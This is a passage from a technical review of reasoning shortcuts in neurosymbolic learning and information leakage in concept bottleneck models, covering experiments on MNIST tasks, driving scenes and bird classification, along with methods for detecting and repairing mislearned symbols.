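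The theorem also leaves out shortcuts that mix several maps, for example by giving each of two readings half the probability. The overview shows that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no mixed ones either, provided the symbolic layer never gains by spreading probability over assignments with different outputs. DeepProbLog meets this condition. Systems based on fuzzy logic, which lets statements be partly true, meet it only with suitable definitions of "and" and "or".

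*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows that it is harder than it looks to tell whether a short list of rules permits shortcuts, even if the network never gives two digits the same name. In the paper's smallest example, a network has to name the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that its names for the first and last digits add up to 3 and so do its names for the middle two. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names, 8 satisfy both constraints.

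An obvious check for shortcuts is whether any two names can be swapped without violating the constraints. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for ruling out shortcuts, because a set of constraints may block every swap of two names and still allow a rotation of three or more. In general, deciding whether a set of constraints leaves no shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set. A person may understand each rule and still be unable to tell whether the rules together determine what the symbols mean.

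### How wrong the symbols can be

A second theorem, which the overview credits to Yang and colleagues (2024), compares two measures of error. Label risk is the average of −log P(correct output), and symbol risk is the average of −log P(true assignment). Both are zero for a perfect front end. Developers can measure label risk from ordinary training data and would like it to limit symbol risk.

Whether training on correct answers produces the right symbols depends on what Yang and colleagues call knowledge complexity. This is the number of assignments that the rules exclude for each output, averaged over the outputs in the data. With N possible assignments, the maximum is N − 1, reached when every output leaves only one assignment possible. In the driving rule with three symbols, "go" excludes seven assignments and "stop" excludes one. If half the pictures call for each action, the complexity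 is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, well below the maximum of 7.

The theorem has two main conditions. The knowledge complexity must be below its maximum, and the network must be flexible enough to learn any relation between pictures and symbols. Under these conditions, a front end can have zero label risk and arbitrarily large symbol risk.

Under the driving rule, such a front end could give each picture that calls for "stop" a probability of 1 − ε for a wrong assignment that also gives "stop", and only ε for the true one. The total for "stop" is still 1, so the label risk is zero. But each of these pictures adds −log ε to the symbol risk, which is about 6.9 if ε is one in a thousand, 13.8 if it is one in a million, and grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

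"Unbounded" sounds worse than it is, partly because it comes from using a logarithm. Symbol accuracy cannot fall below zero, and the front end in this example still gets every "go" picture entirely right. The theorem implies that a perfect score on outputs does not rule out the bad front end, but not that training will find it.

The second condition matters a good deal in practice. In digit addition, if a single network reads the two images one at a time, the symbol error shrinks to zero with the label error, according to a 2023 proof by Wang and colleagues described in the overview. Each digit gives a different sum when added to itself (only 3 gives 6, for example), so pairs of identical digits fix the meaning of every digit. The same argument fails for XOR, because 00 and 11 have the same output.

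### The 2023 experiments

According to Marconato, Teso and Passerini, most researchers in early 2023 still believed that correct rules would produce good symbols, and treated bad symbols as accidents of training. Later that year, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this belief on three kinds of hybrid system. DeepProbLog derives the output by the formula above. The semantic loss adds a training penalty when the network's symbols conflict with the output under the rules, but another neural layer makes the final prediction. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic. All three have the same deterministic shortcuts, because these depend on the rules, not on how a system computes with them.

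The first experiment used two tasks with complete data. One was XOR with three bits, where the network received the true bits as input and so had no images to misread. The other was MNIST-Addition, which involves adding two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training set. For each system, the researchers trained networks from different random starting points until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95, which means nearly perfect outputs. They then checked how many of those 30 had learned a shortcut.

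| Share of near-perfect networks with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST-Addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

The network could have solved the XOR task by copying its input, but it recoded the bits in every one of these runs. Three bits allow 65,535 shortcuts, so a network that learned one of the valid maps at random would almost never learn the correct one.

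In the digit-addition task, a network that reads both images together has far more than 65,535 possible shortcuts, including one that swaps the left and right digits. Yet about one in six networks trained with the semantic loss learned the digits correctly. So networks are not equally likely to learn each valid map, and the number of possible shortcuts is a poor guide to how often they occur.

All the networks in this table process their symbols together. Making the network process each symbol separately reduced the shares to zero, but this depends on having enough different examples.

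Their next task, MNIST-EvenOdd, shows why. Here each network reads its two images separately, but the training set has only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The even digits appear in 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, with each sum in both orders.

Suppose the network reads a 6 as 1. To get 0 + 6 = 6 right, it must read the 0 as 5, and to get 4 + 6 = 10 right, it must read the 4 as 9. Then 4 + 8 = 12 requires it to read the 8 as 3, and 2 + 8 = 10 requires it to read the 2 as 7. It can also reverse these swaps for the odd digits, reading 1 as 6, 3 as 8, 5 as 0, 7 as 2 and 9 as 4. The network then gets all 16 sums right even though it misreads all ten digits.

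The researchers measured both outputs and symbols with the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The maximum is 100. The figures below are averages over ten runs on test images, without any repairs.

| Task | System | Label F1 | Symbol F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
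| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd the symbols are almost always wrong, and guessing digits at random would score higher. Scores this close to zero suggest that the networks learned something systematic, like the even-odd exchange. A developer who looked only at the sums would see nothing wrong with the second and third systems.

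In a smaller test with the digits 0 to 3, symbol scores depended heavily on which arithmetic rule the networks learned. The training set had three pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Networks that learned only to add them had symbol scores of 0.0 on all three systems, with label scores from 67.4 to 99.5. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 still gets all three sums right. Networks that learned only to multiply the same pairs had symbol scores between 37.6 and 78.1. Multiplication forces the network to read the 0 correctly, but it can still misread the 2 because 0 times any number is 0.

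BDD-OIA is the most realistic of the tests. It has about 16,000 training frames from real driving, with 21 yes-or-no symbols such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The researchers used only DeepProbLog here, because it alone of the three guarantees compliance with the safety rules. For moving forward and stopping alone, they put the number of valid maps at 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, which has nearly 700 digits.

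This result is harder to interpret than the others. A label score of 71.4 is far from perfect, so these networks do not strictly fit the definition of a reasoning shortcut, and some of the symbol errors must be ordinary mistakes of perception. The human annotations are also unreliable for some of the symbols that govern left turns. Still, a front end trained directly on the symbol annotations scored 60.3 on the symbols, so the pictures contained much more information than the network that scored 39.4 had extracted.

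More directly, for some actions the front end reported the same assignment for all the different scenes that called for the action. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation was only 0.1 for label score but 6.2 for symbol score. The networks were almost equally good at choosing actions but differed in how well they identified what was in the road, which is what one would expect if training on actions leaves the symbols undetermined.

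### How common shortcuts are

No comparable figures exist for systems in everyday use. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues say that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to gauge, but they cite nine studies from 2018 to 2024 in which hybrid systems learned shortcuts under standard training conditions. They also say that the learned shortcuts often map many scenes to a few assignments, as in the driving test. The rates of 83% to 100% in the 2023 experiments are not reliable estimates for other systems, because they come from small tasks and from networks that read all their symbols together. It is reasonable to conclude that shortcuts are common in benchmarks wherever the rules and data permit them.

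The problem extends beyond systems that learn from labelled outputs. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes the exchange of meanings from a cruder failure, in which the network satisfies the rules trivially. For example, a front end that never reports a pedestrian satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, then stop" in every picture. This is a particular risk when developers have few labelled examples and train mainly on the rules. Systems that learn their rules as well as their symbols can have far more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol.

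Developers increasingly take their symbols from large pretrained models instead of training a front end from scratch. The overview predicts that this will help, because a model that has matched huge numbers of images with captions has probably had to separate elementary properties such as colour and shape. However, it also cites 2025 studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

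The overview also describes a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues of language models that had to produce both the symbols for a task and a program to solve it. The models sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols and still achieved high accuracy. The overview treats this as related to the reasoning shortcut but distinct from it, because no fixed set of rules created the ambiguity. The effect on someone reading the program is much the same, since the answer is right but the named quantities that appear to produce it don't represent what their names suggest.

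## Detecting and repairing wrongly learned symbols

Testing on new kinds of examples sometimes exposes a reasoning shortcut, but measuring label accuracy on more examples like the training data cannot, because a shortcut gets those right by definition. For example, a network that has exchanged the even and odd digits in the even-odd task reads 0 as 5 and 1 as 6. Given a 0 and a 1, a mixed pair of the sort that never occurs in training, it outputs 11. This network gets 12 of the 25 possible pairs of an even and an odd digit wrong, so a test on mixed pairs, like the one in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, reveals the problem. No such test exists for the driving task, because a car that swaps pedestrians and red lights acts correctly in every scene unless the rule changes.

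### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

Two kinds of test need only the rules and the training examples, so a developer can run them before training anything. The tool countrss, described in a 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, estimates how many shortcuts a task permits. It represents each map from true symbols to reported symbols as a grid of zeros and ones, and turns the task into a logical formula that a grid satisfies only if its map never changes an output. The number of solutions is therefore the number of valid maps. Counting them exactly would take too long for most tasks, so countrss uses an approximate method that gives a number close to the true count with high probability. It also assumes that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula would have too many variables.

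Counting valid readings by hand is error-prone even for small tasks. The even-odd task has 36 valid readings of the digits, not the 49 that Marconato and colleagues calculated in 2023. If a network reads 4 as some digit a, it must read 6 as 10 − a, 0 as a − 4, 8 as 12 − a and 2 as a − 2 to fit the training sums. These are all digits only if a is between 4 and 9, which gives six readings of the even digits. The odd digits also have six, so the total is 6 × 6 = 36. Takemura and colleagues found the same total with a logic solver, which counted the correct reading and 35 shortcuts.

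Their method can also certify that a task has no shortcuts. The developer supplies the constraints and the intended meaning of each network output, and the solver searches for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the constraints. If there is none, only the intended meanings fit the constraints. The search took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. Two were certified as having no shortcuts, while both driving tasks reached the search limit of 10,000, so the constraints tested for them may permit many more. However, the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each non-arithmetic task, and a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts.

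The certificate assumes that no two outputs share a meaning, but a trained network can violate this assumption. One of the tasks that passed uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and reads 3 as 2, gets all four sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Without the assumption, all eight tasks have shortcuts.

After training, the most direct test is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true symbol and a column for each reported one. It requires test images with labelled symbols. In 2023, the matrix for a DeepProbLog network trained on the even-odd task showed that the network used only three of the ten digit names. One possible reading that uses only three names calls 0 and 5 "2", calls 1, 2, 6 and 7 "4", and calls 3, 4, 8 and 9 "6". It gets every training sum right even though it misnames every digit. The overview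 also describes a measure of collapse, based on how many possible symbol combinations the network never reports. Collapse would be high here, but the measure misses the exchange of even and odd digits, which keeps all ten names in use.

If a developer finds that a network has only swapped the labels of its symbols, renaming the outputs repairs the error. Renaming cannot repair a merger, because when the network outputs "4" for four different digits, the symbol doesn't show which digit the input was.

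If nobody has labelled any symbols, a developer can train several networks to high accuracy on the task labels and compare the symbols they predict. In a task without shortcuts, networks that predict every task label correctly must also predict the same symbols, so disagreement between such networks is evidence of a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong symbols.

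### Repairs without symbol labels

The simplest repair that has clearly worked is to make the network process each object separately. For the XOR of three bits, this leaves four ways to read a bit: copy it, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. The XOR of 000 is 0 and the XOR of 001 is 1. A constant reading gives the same answer for both, and flipping turns 000 into 111, whose XOR is 1. Copying is the only reading that gives both correct answers, so the share of near-perfect networks with a shortcut fell from 100% to zero in the 2023 experiments. The repair fails for two bits, because flipping both leaves their XOR unchanged.

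Processing objects separately also requires the input to be divided into objects, as two digit images already are. For a street scene, according to the overview, a developer would need someone to draw boxes around the objects or a second trained network to find them, and that network's mistakes would then affect the symbols.

Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the input from the symbols and extra variables for style, such as handwriting. If the front end calls two different digits "4", the symbol doesn't determine which one to draw, so training penalizes the merger. Under the driving rule with three symbols, this reduces the 823,543 valid maps to 7! = 5,040, because every map that rearranges the seven "stop" scenes without merging any survives. In the even-odd task, the one shortcut that keeps all ten digits apart also survives, and reconstruction alone left symbol F1 at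 0.1 or below for all three systems that Marconato and colleagues tested. It also lowered label F1 for two of them, from 98.1 to 76.3 in the worse case. Redrawing a street from 21 yes-or-no symbols is much harder than redrawing a digit.

A developer can also add rules. To separate pedestrians from red lights, the overview suggests a rule that a red and a green light never appear together. When a pedestrian crosses at a green light, a front end that has swapped the two symbols reports both "red light" and "green light", which violates the rule. The rule helps only if the training pictures include such scenes and "green light" is reliable. A front end that drops "green light" whenever it reports "red light" satisfies the rule but still confuses pedestrians with red lights. In arithmetic, a developer often has no rule to add, because another constraint would change the meaning of addition.

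Takemura and colleagues automate a different kind of addition: statements that specify what an output means, such as "this output means 4". Their program finds a shortcut, adds a statement about an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended meaning, and repeats until no shortcut remains. The four arithmetic tasks needed one or two statements each. BDD-OIA, the task based on real driving scenes, needed 21, one for every output, so the constraints in that test did not determine any output's meaning by themselves. On the other driving task, SDD-OIA, the program failed even after 100 rounds. The researchers connect this with the difficulty of finding a smallest repair, but that explanation is puzzling because specifying the meanings of all 21 outputs one at a time should always succeed.

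These added statements specify what individual outputs mean, rather than giving rules about traffic or arithmetic, and someone who knows the intended meanings has to supply them. Choosing the questions well reduces the number of statements needed. In the example with digits 0 to 3 and eight valid readings, asking for the correct name of the first output eliminates six readings, and one more question identifies which of the remaining two is correct.

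### Adding a second task

Training on two tasks that share symbols can eliminate readings that either task alone would allow. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with three pairs of digits whose sums can all come out right even when a model misreads every digit. Adding multiplication as a second task can rule out this misreading because it gives incorrect products.

| True digits | Correct sum | Correct product | Wrong reading | Its sum | Its product |
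|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplication alone leaves other ambiguities, since a network can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as anything. Addition rules out both errors, because swapping 1 and 3 makes 0 + 1 come out as 3, and 0 + 2 = 2 holds only if 2 is read correctly. Only the correct reading of all the digits fits both tasks. When trained on both, all three systems reached symbol F1 scores between 98.3 and 99.8, compared with 0.0 when trained on addition alone.

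The algebra behind this also shows when it will fail. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, so the sum and product determine which two numbers are in a pair, but not which image shows which number. Here the overlap between pairs provides that information, because the digit common to the first two pairs must be 0.

This point applies to the overview's smaller example, where the only pairs are 4 and 5, and 2 and 3. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, so the overview is wrong to conclude that predicting sums and products together leaves only the correct reading. It is right that some second tasks help less than others. A network that predicts each sum and whether the first digit is larger can get both right while reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

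A natural second task to pair with the driving task is driving an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Training on the correct emergency actions would teach the system to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. But in an emergency the ambulance should stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so labelling the correct action for each picture in effect labels the symbol "pedestrian".

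### Labelling the symbols

Labelling the symbols directly lets training penalize wrong symbols as well as wrong outputs. Each labelled scene rules out some maps from scenes to symbols, but a flexible network can learn the labelled scenes and still assign the wrong symbols to others. Under the driving rule with three symbols, labelling v of the seven "stop" scenes leaves 7^(7−v) valid maps. Even with six labelled, the front end can map the seventh to any of seven symbol combinations. In the worst case, every combination of symbols needs a label, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no symbol.

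A network that reads each digit separately should need far fewer labels. In the even-odd task, the reading of 4 determines the readings of all the even digits, and the reading of 9 determines those of the odd ones. Labels for 4 and 9 should therefore be enough. Marconato and colleagues tried this alone and in combination with reconstruction and an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the digit names about equally often. These were the resulting symbol F1 scores:

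| Repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Labels that suffice in theory barely helped two of the three systems when used alone. The confusion matrices show that the semantic-loss network read 4 and 9 correctly but misread other digits, while the DeepProbLog network misread even 4 and 9. The theory describes networks that fit both the sums and the symbol labels perfectly, and ordinary training did not produce one. The semantic loss never scored above 61.5, probably because its extra neural layer can produce correct sums from incorrect symbols.

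Every training frame in BDD-OIA had symbol labels. Training with them raised symbol F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered action F1 from 71.4 to 68.2. The entropy penalty alone gave 48.1 for symbols and 72.1 for actions. A front end trained only on the symbol labels, with the rules applied afterwards, scored 64.8 on actions. It seems that the original system chose actions well partly because its symbols did not have to match their stated meanings. A manufacturer that wants accurate logs may have to accept slightly worse decisions, at least when annotations are as unreliable as some of these were.

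Newer methods get much more from each label by using prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network that turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype of a symbol is the average position of its labelled examples. The network assigns symbols by distance:

P(symbol c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²), with the sum taken over all the competing symbols k,

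where d_c is the distance from the image's point to the prototype of c. If there are two symbols at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one has a probability of about 0.88. Since the rules now act on these distances, training has to move an unlabelled image towards some prototype to satisfy them, and an image that already resembles the labelled 4 moves most easily towards "4".

With one labelled example per symbol, this raised DeepProbLog's symbol F1 from 4% to 96% on the even-odd task, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, which uses scenes of coloured geometric shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts if the images of each symbol form a separate cluster. This condition matters a lot, because one label is enough to name all the 4s if they already lie together. Handwritten digits and coloured shapes suit this method, but "road clear" has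 no typical appearance. The researchers also report improvements on BDD-OIA, though the overview lists both prototypes and symbol labels as failing to prevent all shortcuts there.

In September 2026, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* presented a version that does not need a task-specific training penalty. It stores symbol assignments that satisfy the rules, scores them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best ones. Digit accuracy was 96% on the even-odd task, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes, and 99% on small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, compared with 32%.

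In the Sudoku task, the training label records only whether a four-by-four board is valid. Exchanging all the 1s and 2s on a board never changes its validity, and neither does any other renaming of the four digits. A network therefore could not learn which digit is called "1" from any number of labelled boards, but it could from one labelled image of each digit.

### Warnings about doubtful symbols

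When a developer cannot remove a shortcut, the next best thing is a system that is uncertain about the affected symbols and confident about the rest. The overview calls such a system aware of its shortcuts. For example, a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights but recognizes green lights reliably should report low confidence in its symbols for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence in its symbol for green lights.

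Most front ends cannot express this uncertainty, because they treat the symbols as independent given the picture, which pushes them towards complete confidence in one reading. Suppose the task is to decide whether two handwritten bits differ, and the images show 1 and 0. An aware front end should give the readings 10 and 01 a probability of 0.5 each. If the bits are treated as independent, giving each a 0.5 chance of being 1 also puts half the probability on 00 and 11, which give the wrong answer. A 2025 proof cited in the overview shows that the independence assumption prevents awareness for most sets of rules.

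The method called bears avoids this by using several front ends, usually five to ten, and averaging their predictions. A training penalty favors front ends that learn different shortcuts. If one front end assigns probability 1 to "1, 0" and another assigns probability 1 to "0, 1", their average gives each reading 0.5 and gives "0, 0" and "1, 1" zero. Where the task determines a symbol's meaning, the front ends make the same prediction, so the average still gives it high probability.

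NeSyDM achieves a similar result with a single diffusion model, which starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them in steps. It can reveal the first bit as 1 or 0 with equal probability and then set the second to match. The overview reports that NeSyDM's confidence scores match how often its symbols are right at least as closely as those of bears do, and that the developer doesn't have to choose how many front ends to use. Both methods require more computation than an ordinary front end.

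Neither method corrects a wrong symbol. But an engineer who sees "red light, 0.5" knows that they can't tell from the log why the system stopped, which is more useful than a false entry at 0.99. The warnings also show where labels would help most. In experiments that the overview describes, people labeled the symbols that bears was least certain about, and this removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing symbols by an ordinary front end's confidence.

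### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can label symbols far more cheaply than experts can. Researchers have tested this mostly on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named symbols and then compute the output from them, usually with a simple formula instead of logical rules. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared vision-language models' labels with expert annotations and found that the models were not yet an accurate substitute for experts. Systems trained on the models' labels predicted symbols less accurately, and on some datasets the symbols' scores also carried more information about the input than their names implied.

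That result dates from April 2025, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current ones label common objects. Human labels still helped in more recent work by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026). *Concepts Worth Having* combines expert labels with a vision-language model. Experts label a small part of the data, and a statistical model spreads their labels to other images according to how similarly the vision-language model represents them. The resulting symbols were more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone, even when experts had labelled as little as 1% of the data. Their confidence scores were also better calibrated.

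A vision-language model still relies on human labelling, but at an earlier stage. The model can recognize a pedestrian because people captioned the images it learned from. These captions may be enough for common objects, but a factory or hospital that uses a word in its own way will still need some labels from people who know that usage.

Nearly every repair that substantially improved the symbols in these experiments relied on people to specify meanings, through symbol labels, prototypes or the answers to a second task. The main exception is separate processing, which instead requires the developer to know how to divide the input into objects. Labelling ranged from one image per digit to 21 labels on each of 16,000 driving frames, and even the driving labels left symbol F1 near 60. A developer who wants to show that the symbol "pedestrian" means pedestrian therefore has to collect labelled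 pictures, keep some out of training and count the mistakes, much as the developer of an ordinary image classifier does.

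## How symbol scores can carry hidden information

A front end usually reports each symbol as a score between 0 and 1. Counting its mistakes on labelled pictures shows how often the symbols are right, but scores of 0.83 and 0.93 count the same because both round to "yes". If the rest of the system can learn to tell these scores apart, they may carry information about the picture that the symbol's name does not describe, which researchers call leakage.

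Researchers have studied hidden information in symbol scores mostly in concept bottleneck models, which use a small learned output layer instead of written rules. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical symbols, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 species of birds from 112 yes-or-no symbols, such as black wings. For each species, the bird model's linear output layer multiplies each symbol's score by a weight and adds up the results. The model then picks the species with the highest total. A positive weight on "black wings" for crows seems to mean that black wings are evidence of a crow.

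There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the output layer learns from the true symbols while the front end separately learns to predict them. In sequential training, the front end learns first, and the output layer then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, so mistakes in the output also change how the front end scores the symbols. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Later experiments suggest that some of joint training's advantage comes from leakage.

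### From a score to a different answer

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explained the mechanism with cats and dogs. Suppose the only symbols are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the symbols cannot distinguish them. But the front end sees the whole picture, and it can learn to give "fur" the higher score for cats and "tail" the higher score for dogs. With invented numbers, the output layer might compute

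P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 · (fur − tail))).

| Picture | Fur | Tail | Rounded symbols | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.93 | 0.83 | Yes, yes | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.83 | 0.93 | Yes, yes | 0.12 |

With the rounded symbols, the formula gives 0.5 for both pictures. Symbol accuracy is perfect and the output is usually right, but the explanation is nonsense because, under these weights, having a tail is evidence against being a cat.

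Joint training favors this arrangement. If both scores are 1 for every animal, the output layer can do no better than chance, and its loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 per picture. The scores in the table add a symbol loss of 0.26 but reduce the output loss to 0.13, so the total falls to 0.39. Penalizing symbol errors more heavily does not reliably prevent this, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 work just as well if the output layer's weights are ten times larger, and their symbol loss is only 0.03. In the bird model, Koh and colleagues gave symbol errors a hundredth of the weight of output errors.

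*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct output, c the yes-or-no symbols, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. If cats and dogs are equally common, the yes-or-no symbols leave one bit of uncertainty about the animal and the scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

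A logic engine that receives only "yes" or "no" cannot use the difference between 0.83 and 0.93. The risk that scores carry hidden information is greatest where a trainable layer takes them as input. Some hybrid systems with written rules have such a layer. For example, in systems trained with the semantic loss, a neural layer makes the final prediction.

### The 2021 experiments

If the symbols limit what information reaches the output layer, removing most of them should make the output much worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training knee X-ray models with one symbol instead of ten. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, hardly worse than the 0.42 with all ten symbols. Predictions from the single symbol's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models' scores for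 that symbol therefore carried mostly information about the knee that the symbol's name doesn't describe.

Margeloiu and colleagues thought that sequential training avoided the problem, because the front end is trained without regard to how its output will be used. The errors under sequential training were close to those from the true symbol but slightly lower for nine of the ten symbols, which suggests that the scores still carried a little hidden information.

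In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed more clearly that sequential training can leak information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a front end on two symbols, "is 4" and "is 5", which were both false for every remaining image. A second network used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. By chance it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

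The score depends on how far an image lies from the front end's boundary between "yes" and "no", so two "no" images can have different scores. In this experiment, the "is 4" score roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. A score's usefulness for prediction is therefore poor evidence that the named symbol matters. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for "increased tremors". The model's success would not show that tremors and the disease occur together in the data.

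They also tested a model that lacked a symbol it needed. It had to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had symbols for only two of them. Someone who knew only those two signs could be right at most 75% of the time, because the answer is certain when the signs agree, but a guess has only a 50% chance of being right when they differ. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time. Adding a spare unit without a label did not solve the problem. The unit did not consistently represent the missing symbol, and the two named scores still carried information about it.

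The bird data make another kind of hidden information likely. Koh and colleagues labelled attributes by species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, whatever its photograph shows. A network can therefore get "leg colour" right by recognizing the species, without using the part of the image that shows the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the leg colour symbol, and none of the maps highlighted the legs. They caution that the mapping methods may be at fault, but species-level labels would produce the same result.

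### The price of yes-or-no symbols

The obvious remedy is to round the scores to yes or no before the output layer receives them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose symbols were unrelated to the answer. A model using scores was still highly accurate, while one using yes-or-no symbols was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

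Havasi and colleagues measured how much this remedy reduces performance on the bird photographs. Their symbol accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 symbols are right.

| What the output layer receives | All symbols right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, symbol errors weighted 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Scores, joint training, symbol errors weighted 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
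| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes-or-no symbols | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no symbols, each predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

A model that got each symbol right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also have a figure of about 0.1%, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. Models with yes-or-no symbols were about three percentage points less accurate than the best model that used scores. Predicting the symbols one after another reduced the gap to one point. This lets the front end learn, for example, that an animal with fur does not have scales. However, the yes-or-no models used a two-layer network as their output layer, which is harder to read than the linear layer in the other models, and some of their accuracy may come from that network.

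The loss of accuracy is small here because the 112 symbols contain all the information needed to identify the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results with only 22 of them. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%, and its symbols were almost as accurate as the first model's.

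Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and that developers should use it. The proposed training method also penalizes wrong outputs when every symbol has its true value, which makes the output layer more likely to keep using the symbols. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in the resulting model were also among the five largest in the independently trained one. But hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones, and most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the 500 unnamed numbers.

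Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that if important symbols are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining why a bird is a crow with explaining why the model answered "crow". Twenty-two symbols may not be enough to explain why the bird is a crow, but if the model computes its answer only from those symbols, they do explain its answer, even when it is wrong. A developer may reasonably prefer a model with leakage because it is more accurate, but its named symbols explain less of what it does.

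Espinosa Zarlenga sets two conditions for benign leakage. The extra numbers must contain the relevant information that the symbols lack, and the information about each symbol must stay in that symbol's own score. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, yet still give worse answers when a person corrects its symbols.

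Yes-or-no symbols can carry hidden information too. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful symbols with random divisions of the space of possible images. With 100 such divisions, a network could classify digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy from the yes-or-no values and 92% from the scores. A large enough set of irrelevant symbols can describe an image quite well, even if each symbol provides only one bit.

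### Measuring and reducing leakage

Leakage often improves the output, so a developer will not notice it from label accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the output, one from the true symbols and one from the front end's scores. If the classifier trained on the scores is more accurate, the scores contain information about the output that the true symbols do not. The test requires symbol labels, and a simple classifier may miss information that a larger output layer could use.

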